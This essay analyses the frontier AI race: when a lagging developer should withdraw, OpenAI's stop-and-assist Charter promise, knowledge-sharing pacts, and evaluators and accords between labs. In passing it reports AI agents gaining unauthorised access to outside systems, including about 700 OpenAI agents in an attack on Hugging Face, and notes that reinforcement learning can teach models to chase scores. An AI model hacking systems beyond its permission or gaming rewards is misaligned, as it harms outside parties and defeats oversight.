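Suppose Ash has a 30 per cent chance of winning, either AI would be safe half the time if they race, and Birch's would be safe 80 per cent of the time if Ash left. At an enmity of 0.5, staying is worth 0.325 to Ash and withdrawing is worth 0.4. Withdrawing is better at any enmity below two thirds, so Ash can care a lot about who wins and still want to leave. The table shows the enmity below which Ash should withdraw, again assuming that either AI would be safe half the time in a race.

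| Ash's chance of winning | Birch 60% safe alone | Birch 80% safe alone | Birch 100% safe alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Even with an equal chance of winning, Ash should sometimes leave, provided that Birch becomes safer without it.

A laggard has more reason to stay in the race if it thinks the leader is careless. Suppose Ash believes that its own AI would have a 90 per cent chance of being safe, while Birch's would have a 30 per cent chance in a race and a 40 per cent chance without one. If Ash again has a 30 per cent chance of winning and feels no enmity, staying is worth 0.48 and withdrawing 0.40. At zero enmity, a laggard should leave only if the leader working alone would be safer than the race is on average. As Bostrom remarked, most developers probably think they are unusually careful, so most will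 conclude that they should stay.

A departure does the most good when it leaves the leader with no competitors. In the blind race, where no team knows anyone's capability, when enmity and the capability ceiling are both 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.20 in a field of five, 0.25 in a field of four, 0.33 in a field of three and 0.50 in a field of two. A team with no competitors can be completely safe. Leaving a field of five therefore raises a team's own expected payoff only from 0.12 to 0.125, while leaving a field of two raises it from 0.375 to 0.5. With OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all competing, one company's exit would remove only part of the pressure on the leader to cut safety.

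In the same model with two teams, a team benefits from leaving the race only when enmity is between about 0.30 and 0.82. Above that range, a team would rather race, despite the risk, than let its rival win. Below that range, both teams are already so careful that one leaving would add little safety, so each prefers to keep its even chance of winning.

Inside that range, each team would rather the other left. At an enmity of 0.5, a team gets 1 if its rival leaves, 0.5 if it leaves and 0.375 if neither does. Two equal teams could therefore each wait for the other to leave. When one team is clearly behind, it is the obvious one to leave, and the teams could promise to follow that rule before either knows which will be behind.

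### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In April 2018, when it was still a non-profit research laboratory, OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It was concerned that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. OpenAI thus came close to declaring zero enmity toward any project that met the conditions.

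The clause's conditions fit the laggard's calculation fairly well. OpenAI would welcome the success of a project that shared its values, so e would be low. A project that cared about safety would presumably be careful once it faced less competition, so b′ would be high. But the calculation also depends on how careful OpenAI would be if it won and how many other developers would keep racing, and the clause doesn't cover either.

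OpenAI also did not specify who would judge whether a rival shared its values, took enough care and was close enough to AGI. By default OpenAI would decide for itself, and if it wanted to stay in the race, it could conclude that the rival failed any one of these conditions. It could also justify continuing by citing the Charter, which commits it to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities on the ground that advocacy alone would not be enough.

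By 2026 there was a serious argument that the conditions had been met. Anthropic, whose founders include former OpenAI staff, presents itself as a safety-minded company, and Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown* reported in August that it had overtaken OpenAI in revenue growth and valuation. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* said the company expected that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. If OpenAI thought it was that far along, it would have difficulty arguing that a rival ahead of it was far from AGI.

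OpenAI could dispute every step. Sales of coding tools measure commercial success rather than progress towards AGI, and an AI that does much of a laboratory's research may still fall short of AGI. OpenAI could also question Anthropic's care. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, notes that models from both companies gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It considers OpenAI's case arguably the worst, because around 700 of its AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI would therefore struggle to justify staying in the race by claiming to be more careful than Anthropic.

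In practice it fought to catch up. Mint describes new models for coding and other professional work, a reshuffle of senior staff, and volume discounts to win business customers from Anthropic.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement that OpenAI published on 26 April 2026, also omits the promise. Altman expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding further. OpenAI could pause and collaborate in this way without leaving the race. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

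### Whether the promise still binds OpenAI

That conclusion goes too far, because the new principles did not repeal the Charter. Altman does not mention it, and it was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. According to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the text has not changed since at least March 2019. Its legal standing, however, has changed.

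Before October 2025, the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit, as Not For Private Gain points out. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed replacing this arm with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The proposal did not mention the Charter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, could have opposed the plan, and they used that power to obtain concessions.

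The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists as one condition that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot disown the Charter on its own.

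The Charter's stop-and-assist clause is much weaker. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats the condition as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, but adds that the commitment would legally bind the company only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI has not done. The California agreement requires 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, but amending the Charter is not one of them. The agreement also applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so a rival probably could not sue for OpenAI's help.

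A better legal argument rests on another condition, which requires the new company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The stop-and-assist clause appears under the heading "Long-term safety" in the Charter, so a decision to withdraw looks like a safety issue. If so, the directors could not refuse to withdraw on the ground that it would ruin investors. However, OpenAI has not published how broadly it interprets "safety and security", and a company could argue that whether to compete at all is a business decision.

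On balance, the Charter still binds OpenAI as a general commitment, but the promise to stop competing and assist a rival is close to unenforceable. An attorney general could go to court if OpenAI took the Charter down or openly rejected it. But a judge would be very unlikely to decide that Anthropic was value-aligned, safety-conscious and two years from AGI, and then order OpenAI's engineers to help it.

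The decision would therefore rest with directors who have little reason to make it. By September 2026, all but one member of the non-profit's board also sat on the company's board. The exception, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee, which can halt the release of a model. Kolter testified at the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally delayed models twice. Delaying a release is a much smaller step than closing a research programme and helping a competitor.

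The non-profit would also lose a lot of money. In the restructuring, it received a 26 per cent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this right may lead the non-profit to favour speed over caution. Leaving the race would almost certainly make the right worthless. Since the Charter leaves the terms open, OpenAI could ask for shares in the leader in exchange for its help. Such a deal would face the same antitrust problems as any agreement between competitors to stop competing.

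Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission, due in late 2026, that it was still committed to the clause, and to describe how it was preparing to carry it out. This would be an easy way to test whether OpenAI takes the promise seriously, because a company that intended to keep it would at least need to know which of its staff would assist, what it would hand over and who would decide.

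### The approach to Anthropic in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and approached Dario Amodei about merging with his rival company, Anthropic, hoping to persuade him to take over as chief executive, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*. The idea did not get very far.

The fullest first-hand account comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then its chief scientist and a board member. In a deposition that became public in 2025, he said that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). He said the talks failed because of "practical obstacles", which the Marketing AI Institute thinks probably involved the companies' agreements with their investors. He also said that Helen Toner, another board member, had suggested the merger. Toner publicly disputed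 this account.

The episode is weak evidence about withdrawal, because the board was looking for a new chief executive and a merger would have kept OpenAI's staff and technology in the race. It does show that a board may be able to give a rival little help if employees object. Within days, nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and Altman returned. Directors can order a company to stop competing, but helping a rival requires willing engineers, who may prefer to join a third developer that is still racing.

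### Paying the laggard in knowledge

OpenAI's clause relies on goodwill, but a laggard with none might leave in exchange for payment. In the earlier example, Ash has a 30 per cent chance of winning. If its enmity is 1, staying in the race is worth 0.15 to it. Withdrawing in exchange for just under 19 per cent of Birch's prize would be worth the same, because Birch's AI would then be safe 80 per cent of the time. Birch would expect 0.65 after paying, compared with 0.35 in the race if it too cared only about its own win. With a larger share for Ash, both could do much better than by racing, because disaster would be less likely.

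But Birch may stop paying once Ash is too far behind to threaten it, and Ash may take the money and keep racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposes that the leader offer knowledge instead of money.

In the model, two states accumulate discoveries about AI over many periods. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period and gives it a fixed chance of making a discovery. Any discovery at the frontier may be the breakthrough that ends the race, but nobody knows in advance which one. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Each state gets the full value of the discoveries only it has made, and the two split the value of those they have in common. After the breakthrough, the winner receives a benefit in every later period and the loser takes a loss.

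Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so its lead stays the same, but it keeps the breakthrough for itself. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, the pact ends for good and they race. If the pact holds, the leader is certain to win, the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without having to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

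Whether the leader and laggard keep the pact depends on how far apart they are. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing one, and each frontier discovery has a one in ten chance of being the breakthrough. Research adds expected accident losses of 0.25 per period for each state, and the future counts for 5 per cent less with each period. The winner gains 1 per period and the other state loses 4. The pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard would rather race if the lead is one, and the leader would rather stop sharing if it is three or more.

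For a laggard, catching up by one discovery is worth 0.45 per period, or 8.55 in total after discounting. A 40 per cent chance of that is worth 3.42, while a period of research lowers the laggard's payoff by 1.25, including accidents. It will therefore keep researching even when it has no hope of the breakthrough, unless the leader gives it the discoveries. Giving one away lowers the leader's payoff by the same 8.55. Losing the breakthrough would lower it by 95, so the leader shares readily while the laggard is a real threat and becomes less willing to as the threat fades. If a discovery were worth less than about 0.33 per period, a laggard far enough behind would stop researching without any pact.

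Another example complicates the argument that shared purpose helps. If the loser's penalty is only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would give up the breakthrough at any distance, but the leader won't share at any distance because it no longer fears losing enough, so they race. Lower enmity also makes losing hurt less, so it might seem that goodwill could destroy the pact.

Whether goodwill preserves the pact depends on what it covers. The states in the model are entirely selfish, and sharing a discovery only moves 8.55 from one to the other. A leader that valued the laggard's gains as highly as its own would lose nothing by sharing, and would avoid the laggard's research expenses and accidents. Friendly rivals could therefore keep the pact however far apart they were in the race. The danger comes from rivals that mind losing less but care no more about each other than before.

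Paying a laggard in cash to leave the race can fail in cases where sharing knowledge with it would work. If the leader pays the laggard only to stay idle, its lead grows with every discovery until the laggard is no longer worth paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would resume racing shortly before the payments stopped. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so the agreement fails from the start. Stafford and Trager find that this happens when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away. Under some other conditions only cash works, and cash would not have this problem if a court could enforce the payments.

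The pact can hold even when one side can't see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager test a version in which the laggard can do research in secret, and the laggard still keeps the pact in some cases, such as when accidents would do a lot of damage or the breakthrough is far off. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell this apart from cheating.

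A real-world case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons. Several states that could have built a bomb within about a decade objected, and from 1967 the superpowers added articles on sharing peaceful technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

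It is uncertain how much of this restraint resulted from the sharing. Stafford and Trager cite research finding that the prospect of civilian nuclear help persuaded states to join the treaty. They also acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies mattered, and that some studies find countries more likely to seek weapons after receiving such help. A similar pact over AI would run the same risk, perhaps to a greater degree, because an older AI system may be useful for building a newer one.

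Stafford and Trager leave one further possibility for later work. A developer or government that cared mainly about safety could offer its help to whichever competitor was safest. Competitors would then have a reason to take care before anyone had withdrawn. OpenAI's clause could have worked this way, since a laboratory could earn OpenAI's help by being safety-conscious, but only if rivals had believed OpenAI would give it.

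### Vaccine makers and the atomic bomb

Large organisations have occasionally dropped a project and helped a competitor. In January 2021 the drug company Merck abandoned both its COVID-19 vaccine candidates because they produced weaker immune responses than natural infection. In March it agreed to help make the vaccine of Johnson & Johnson, a competitor whose production was behind schedule. The US government brokered the deal and offered up to about $269 million to adapt Merck's factories.

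Merck's example is more about helping a rival than about stopping. Merck had no vaccine left in the race when it agreed to help, so p, its chance of winning in the laggard's calculation, was zero. A competitor with no chance of winning should help whenever doing so improves the outcome, unless it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Government money covered Merck's costs, so helping required little goodwill.

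Sanofi, a French drug company, helped a competitor while still developing its own vaccine with GSK. That vaccine had fallen months behind after early trials found a weak response in older people. Under pressure from the French government to put its factories to use, Sanofi agreed in January 2021 to finish and package more than 125 million doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in Frankfurt. It was paid as a contractor, and European regulators approved its own vaccine in November 2022.

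As with the drug start-ups that shared investors, neither case can tell us whether a leader takes more care once a competitor has gone.

Britain's atomic project is a closer parallel, because Britain gave up an independent effort that might eventually have succeeded. In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in showing that a bomb was feasible, and the British government responded coolly to an American suggestion of a joint project. A year later the American programme was overtaking Britain's. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early work was losing its value as a bargaining asset and that Britain should merge the projects while it still had something to contribute. By January 1943 the Americans saw less need for British help and restricted the exchange of information.

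Up to that point, events resemble Stafford and Trager's model: Britain was unwilling to deal while the projects were close, and the United States lost interest as it drew ahead. The alliance against Germany brought them back together. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool the work in the United States. Britain was short of money and industrial capacity, German bombers could reach its factories, and both countries feared that Germany might build a bomb first.

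In return, British scientists joined the American laboratories, including Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb. Britain also gained seats on a joint policy committee and a promise that neither country would use the weapon against third parties without the other's consent. But Churchill let the American president decide Britain's share of the post-war industrial benefits. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full cooperation after the defeat of Japan unless both decided to end it.

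The promise was not kept after Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Churchill lost power that July. In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act prohibited the United States from sharing atomic information with any other country, including Britain. The senators who wrote the law did not know about the wartime agreements, which were secret. Britain had moved many of its best people to the American project, but it had no court that could enforce its claim.

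A laboratory that sent its engineers to help a leader would be in much the same position. Its best protection would be a public agreement binding the leader's successors, and enough staff and computing power to start again. Britain kept some ability to start again because its scientists came home with much of what they had learned. The government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

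## Whether competitors can know that they share a purpose

A developer that slows down for a rival, or closes its own programme to help one, has to judge whether the rival's stated goals for advanced AI are its real ones and whether the rival will be careful. Public statements are poor evidence of either. Britain took a similar risk when it moved its atomic bomb scientists to the United States, relying on promises that Congress later overrode.

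### The argument from distrust

The leading developers describe their aims in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic exists to help the world gain the benefits of AI while reducing the risk from every company's models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control. If both statements are sincere, the companies want nearly the same thing.

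But an insincere company would publish the same words, because they help it recruit staff, reassure customers and influence lawmakers. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would favour his company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That may well be right, but a rival that relied on this judgement when deciding whether to slow down would risk far more than a journalist does in making it.

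Even sincere developers may each think themselves the more careful, as Bostrom remarked. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated Anthropic's likely reasoning by supposing that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. A company that believed this would refuse to stop alone, even if it did not care who won, and so would a rival with the same opinion of itself.

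The basic race model can be extended to measure the harm. In a blind race, where no team knows anyone's capability, suppose each team thinks that a rival's AI would be only k times as likely to be safe as its own if both took the same precautions. It then values a rival's win at (1 − e)k times its own win, where e is enmity, so it behaves as if its enmity were

1 − (1 − e)k.

In the commenter's example, k is 0.75. The table shows the percentage chance of disaster for two teams with capabilities of up to 0.5, assuming that they are equally competent but underrate each other.

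| Enmity | k = 1 (no distrust) | k = 0.75 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 43 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 67 |
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

An enmity of 0.25 is harmless here on its own, as is a k of 0.75, but together they produce a 43 per cent chance of disaster. Two altruists who each think the other half as safe are as dangerous as two rivals who trust each other but have an enmity of 0.5. Distrust makes no difference between bitter enemies, because a team that regards a rival's success as a disaster does not care how safe the rival is. Distrust does the most damage among developers that otherwise share a purpose, and the damage increases with the number of developers. Five teams with no enmity and a k of 0.75 cause a disaster 60 per cent of the time.

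One weakness of the argument is that the developers cannot all be the most careful. A developer that knows its rivals think just as highly of themselves should trust its own opinion less. In an essay on principles for the AGI race, William Saunders suggests choosing rules that would be good for anyone in a similar position to adopt. He hopes that good principles will help people tell a justified race from "hubristic self-delusion". Racing whenever you think you are the safest is a bad rule by Saunders' test, because nearly every developer would race if they all followed it. But a developer can't work out which of its rivals deserves to be trusted through modesty alone.

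### What the founders feared about their rivals

OpenAI began partly out of distrust of Google, which had bought Hassabis's company DeepMind in 2014. In a May 2015 email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI that December, wrote in 2016 that a win for DeepMind would be very bad news because he believed the company wanted one mind to rule the world.

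By September 2017 the founders distrusted one another as well. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI was meant to prevent an AGI dictatorship. They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and that it would therefore be a bad idea to give Musk enough control to become a dictator himself. They also asked Altman why he was so keen to be chief executive, and whether AGI was his main motivation. If people who had worked towards the same declared mission for nearly two years could not tell what drove one another, a competitor relying on press releases is unlikely to be able to tell either.

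Lawyers chose which emails to put before the court, and the 2017 messages come from a fight over who would run the company, so they probably show the founders at their most suspicious. Still, their fears were mainly about control. The argument from distrust assumes that each developer would welcome a safe success by another. OpenAI's founders seem to have thought that an AI that worked exactly as its makers intended could still be terrible in the wrong hands, and better safety tests or other proof of a rival's care would not have reduced that enmity.

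Concern about safety played a larger part in the founding of Anthropic. Amodei, a former vice president of OpenAI, has said he co-founded Anthropic in 2021 to build safer and more trusted models (Anderson Morris, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*). In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy people with sincere motives, although he did not name Altman. Sutskever stayed at OpenAI and came to have similar doubts. In a 2023 memo for fellow directors, discussed in his deposition, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. A law firm that later reviewed Altman's dismissal concluded that his conduct had not required it.

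Distrust helped create new competitors, including Musk's own company, xAI, in 2023. A founder who joins the race to make it safer has to outweigh any danger that an extra competitor adds, either by being much more careful than the others or by changing what they do. Amodei claims to have changed his rivals' behavior through a "Race to the Top", in which they copy Anthropic's safety research and responsible practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into both the "Race to the Top" and the race to advance AI faster, and that the standard it sets is still woefully inadequate.

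### Publishing goals, governance and capabilities

If developers distrust one another because they know too little, they could publish more. Rivals can learn from a charter, or from an account of who appoints the board, who could overrule a chief executive and on what grounds. This is some evidence of the developer's aims, but only while somebody can enforce the document. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it stayed on its website after the promise had become almost unenforceable.

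In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released more sensitive information, the company's record of pretraining loss. This loss, also expressed as perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Altman and Brockman then proposed using perplexity, alongside other tests, to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company could pass each limit only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety and human capabilities grew.

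Altman and Brockman gave no figure for any limit. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has so far given up nothing for the idea, while its rivals have gained useful information from the disclosure. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want common limits, since they would stop less cautious companies from overtaking it.

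Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. Among his examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit based on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

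Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a cap might push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would rather combine tests of finished models with resident outside auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Anthropic had already adopted versions of the last two, so such rules would suit it, but the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is still hard to rebut.

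Each company gave the other sensitive data, which is a modest sign of good faith. But a rival can learn from loss figures only how far a company has got, not what precautions it takes or what it would do after winning. In the basic race model, knowing how far competitors have got can even make a disaster more likely. A rival that doubts a company is careful would learn more from its safety records.

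### Letting outsiders check

An outside monitor could examine those records without passing trade secrets to competitors. In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that each leading company give a team of evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and study how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised the same that day, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

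Such evaluators could provide direct evidence of how careful a company is by checking whether it ran its tests, what it did about bad results and whether managers listened to warnings. They would learn less about its aims, because nobody can observe what its leaders would do with a decisive lead until they have one.

The promise to give evaluators access is a better signal than a mission statement, because a company that planned to cut corners would have more to fear from an evaluator than a careful company would. The companies have not fully kept this promise. Mowshowitz writes that evaluators have received useful access, but less than employees have, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

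On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Brockman of OpenAI and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promises to control the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

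The accord is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties, does not limit the speed of development and does not require companies to publish audit results. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and claimed to see "a lot of commonality" among the leaders.

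The signatures are very weak evidence of a shared purpose. The companies gave up almost nothing by signing, and it helped them present self-regulation as an alternative to law, so a company that cared nothing for safety would probably have signed too. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Basu adds that on the same day the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The best argument for the accord is that an auditor who saw such warnings and could report them might do some good.

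Even good audits would leave the companies with a reason to hurry. If audits made safety research more productive, laboratories in Gan's model would race faster in response and lose 26 to 34 per cent of the gain in safety.

### Restraint that costs something

An act of restraint is better evidence of a company's care for safety than a promise is if a careless company would lose too much by copying it. Suppose any company that delays a release loses 5 points through lost sales and a smaller lead. A careful company values the added safety at 4 points, and a careless one values it at 1. If the delay also earns praise worth R points from staff, investors and lawmakers, the careful company will delay when R is above 1, and the careless one when R is above 4. The delay distinguishes them only when R is between 1 and 4. If R is above 4, both delay, and observers can't tell which company is careful.

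On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted higher standards of alignment and security, and needed time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

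Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic's lead over China is in that range, the delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of it. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

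Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one. But its author accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Companies can make their claims of restraint more credible by including them in documents of this kind.

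The delay also served Anthropic's interests. Some of this work protected the weights, its most valuable property, from theft, and the company had reason to do that whatever it thought about safety. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as much of a loss. They may not have been rewarding it either, since Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day. In the terms of the example, the value of the praise is unknown, and it could easily have been high enough for a careless company to delay too.

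OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which Altman and Brockman said came "at a real competitive cost". Brockman said the company also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. This was probably expensive, but it came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when almost any company would have needed to repair its defences. Anthropic's delay, which followed no such emergency, is somewhat better evidence of care.

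A commenter in the discussion StanislavKrym started noted that OpenAI's problems had delayed it by about as much time as Anthropic was giving up. If so, Anthropic could accept its delay partly because its main rival had just slowed down. Neither pause is much evidence of whether the companies would welcome each other's success, because a company can fear causing a disaster and still care a great deal about who wins.

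### What employees carry between companies

People who have worked for two developers can compare them from experience. They know whether safety staff can stop a release and how often deadlines override safety concerns. Confidentiality agreements limit what they can tell a new employer about technology, but they can still judge how careful their former colleagues were, and their new colleagues can ask whether they would trust those people.

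To put pressure on rivals, Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead both Anthropic and its rivals. Even if the method works, rivals could adopt a practice to attract good staff without caring about its purpose.

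Departures provide evidence too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If Coxon is right, the fear that these companies express in public is real, at least among their staff. That fear is compatible with racing, since the people who feel it are still building AI. People who resign in protest are unlikely to describe a company fairly, and new employees have a reason to flatter it. The best informed witnesses may be people who have moved back and forth between laboratories or have friends at several. Even they know more about the aims of engineers than about those of directors and investors, who would decide what to do if their company won.

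### Promises to slow down if others do

Several leaders have said that they would slow down if others did too, as Hassabis did at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. After Amodei's September essay, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also supported the proposal. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had pledged in June to slow down if every rival did the same. It dismissed the pledge as one Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of its rivals would always refuse.

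That objection is hasty. When Ash valued a win by Birch at 50 points, it would test only if it expected Birch to test. Such a developer would sincerely promise to test if its rival did, and would be foolish to promise it unconditionally. But a developer that places no value on a rival's win could make the same conditional promise, expecting that no agreement would ever be reached. If someone offered them an agreement with inspections, the sincere developer would have every reason to accept, while the other would keep finding fault with the terms.

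Nobody has yet made such an offer to all the main companies. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, a problem that shared evaluators could reduce. Amodei points out that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Both explanations are plausible, but they also give the companies an excuse to carry on as they are.

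Amodei's own position is unclear. In January he too said he would prefer a pause that everyone joined. In November he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits and he thinks it can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would not, distrust of rivals is only part of why Anthropic continues to develop AI.

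### The United States and China

Governments that compete over AI have less in common than companies in the same city. Trump has described the contest with China as one with "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place. Fortune reported that in May 2026 he called off signing an order on frontier AI because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. He later signed a revised version. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China but also to keep its export controls, which are meant to hold China back. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which replied that Amodei's plan was an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The suspicion is understandable because a slowdown on those terms would leave the United States ahead.

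A shared fear might still be enough for cooperation, since two governments can both want to avoid a catastrophe without approving of each other's aims. Suppose that each values its own victory at 100 points, the other's at 0 and a loss of control over AI at minus 900. Enmity is then only 0.1, and a blind race between the two would be completely safe. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States and China both face a real danger of losing control, and that a race could also set off a war. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has less to fear from slowing down than Trump supposes, and by refusing to slow down it could provoke the race it fears losing.

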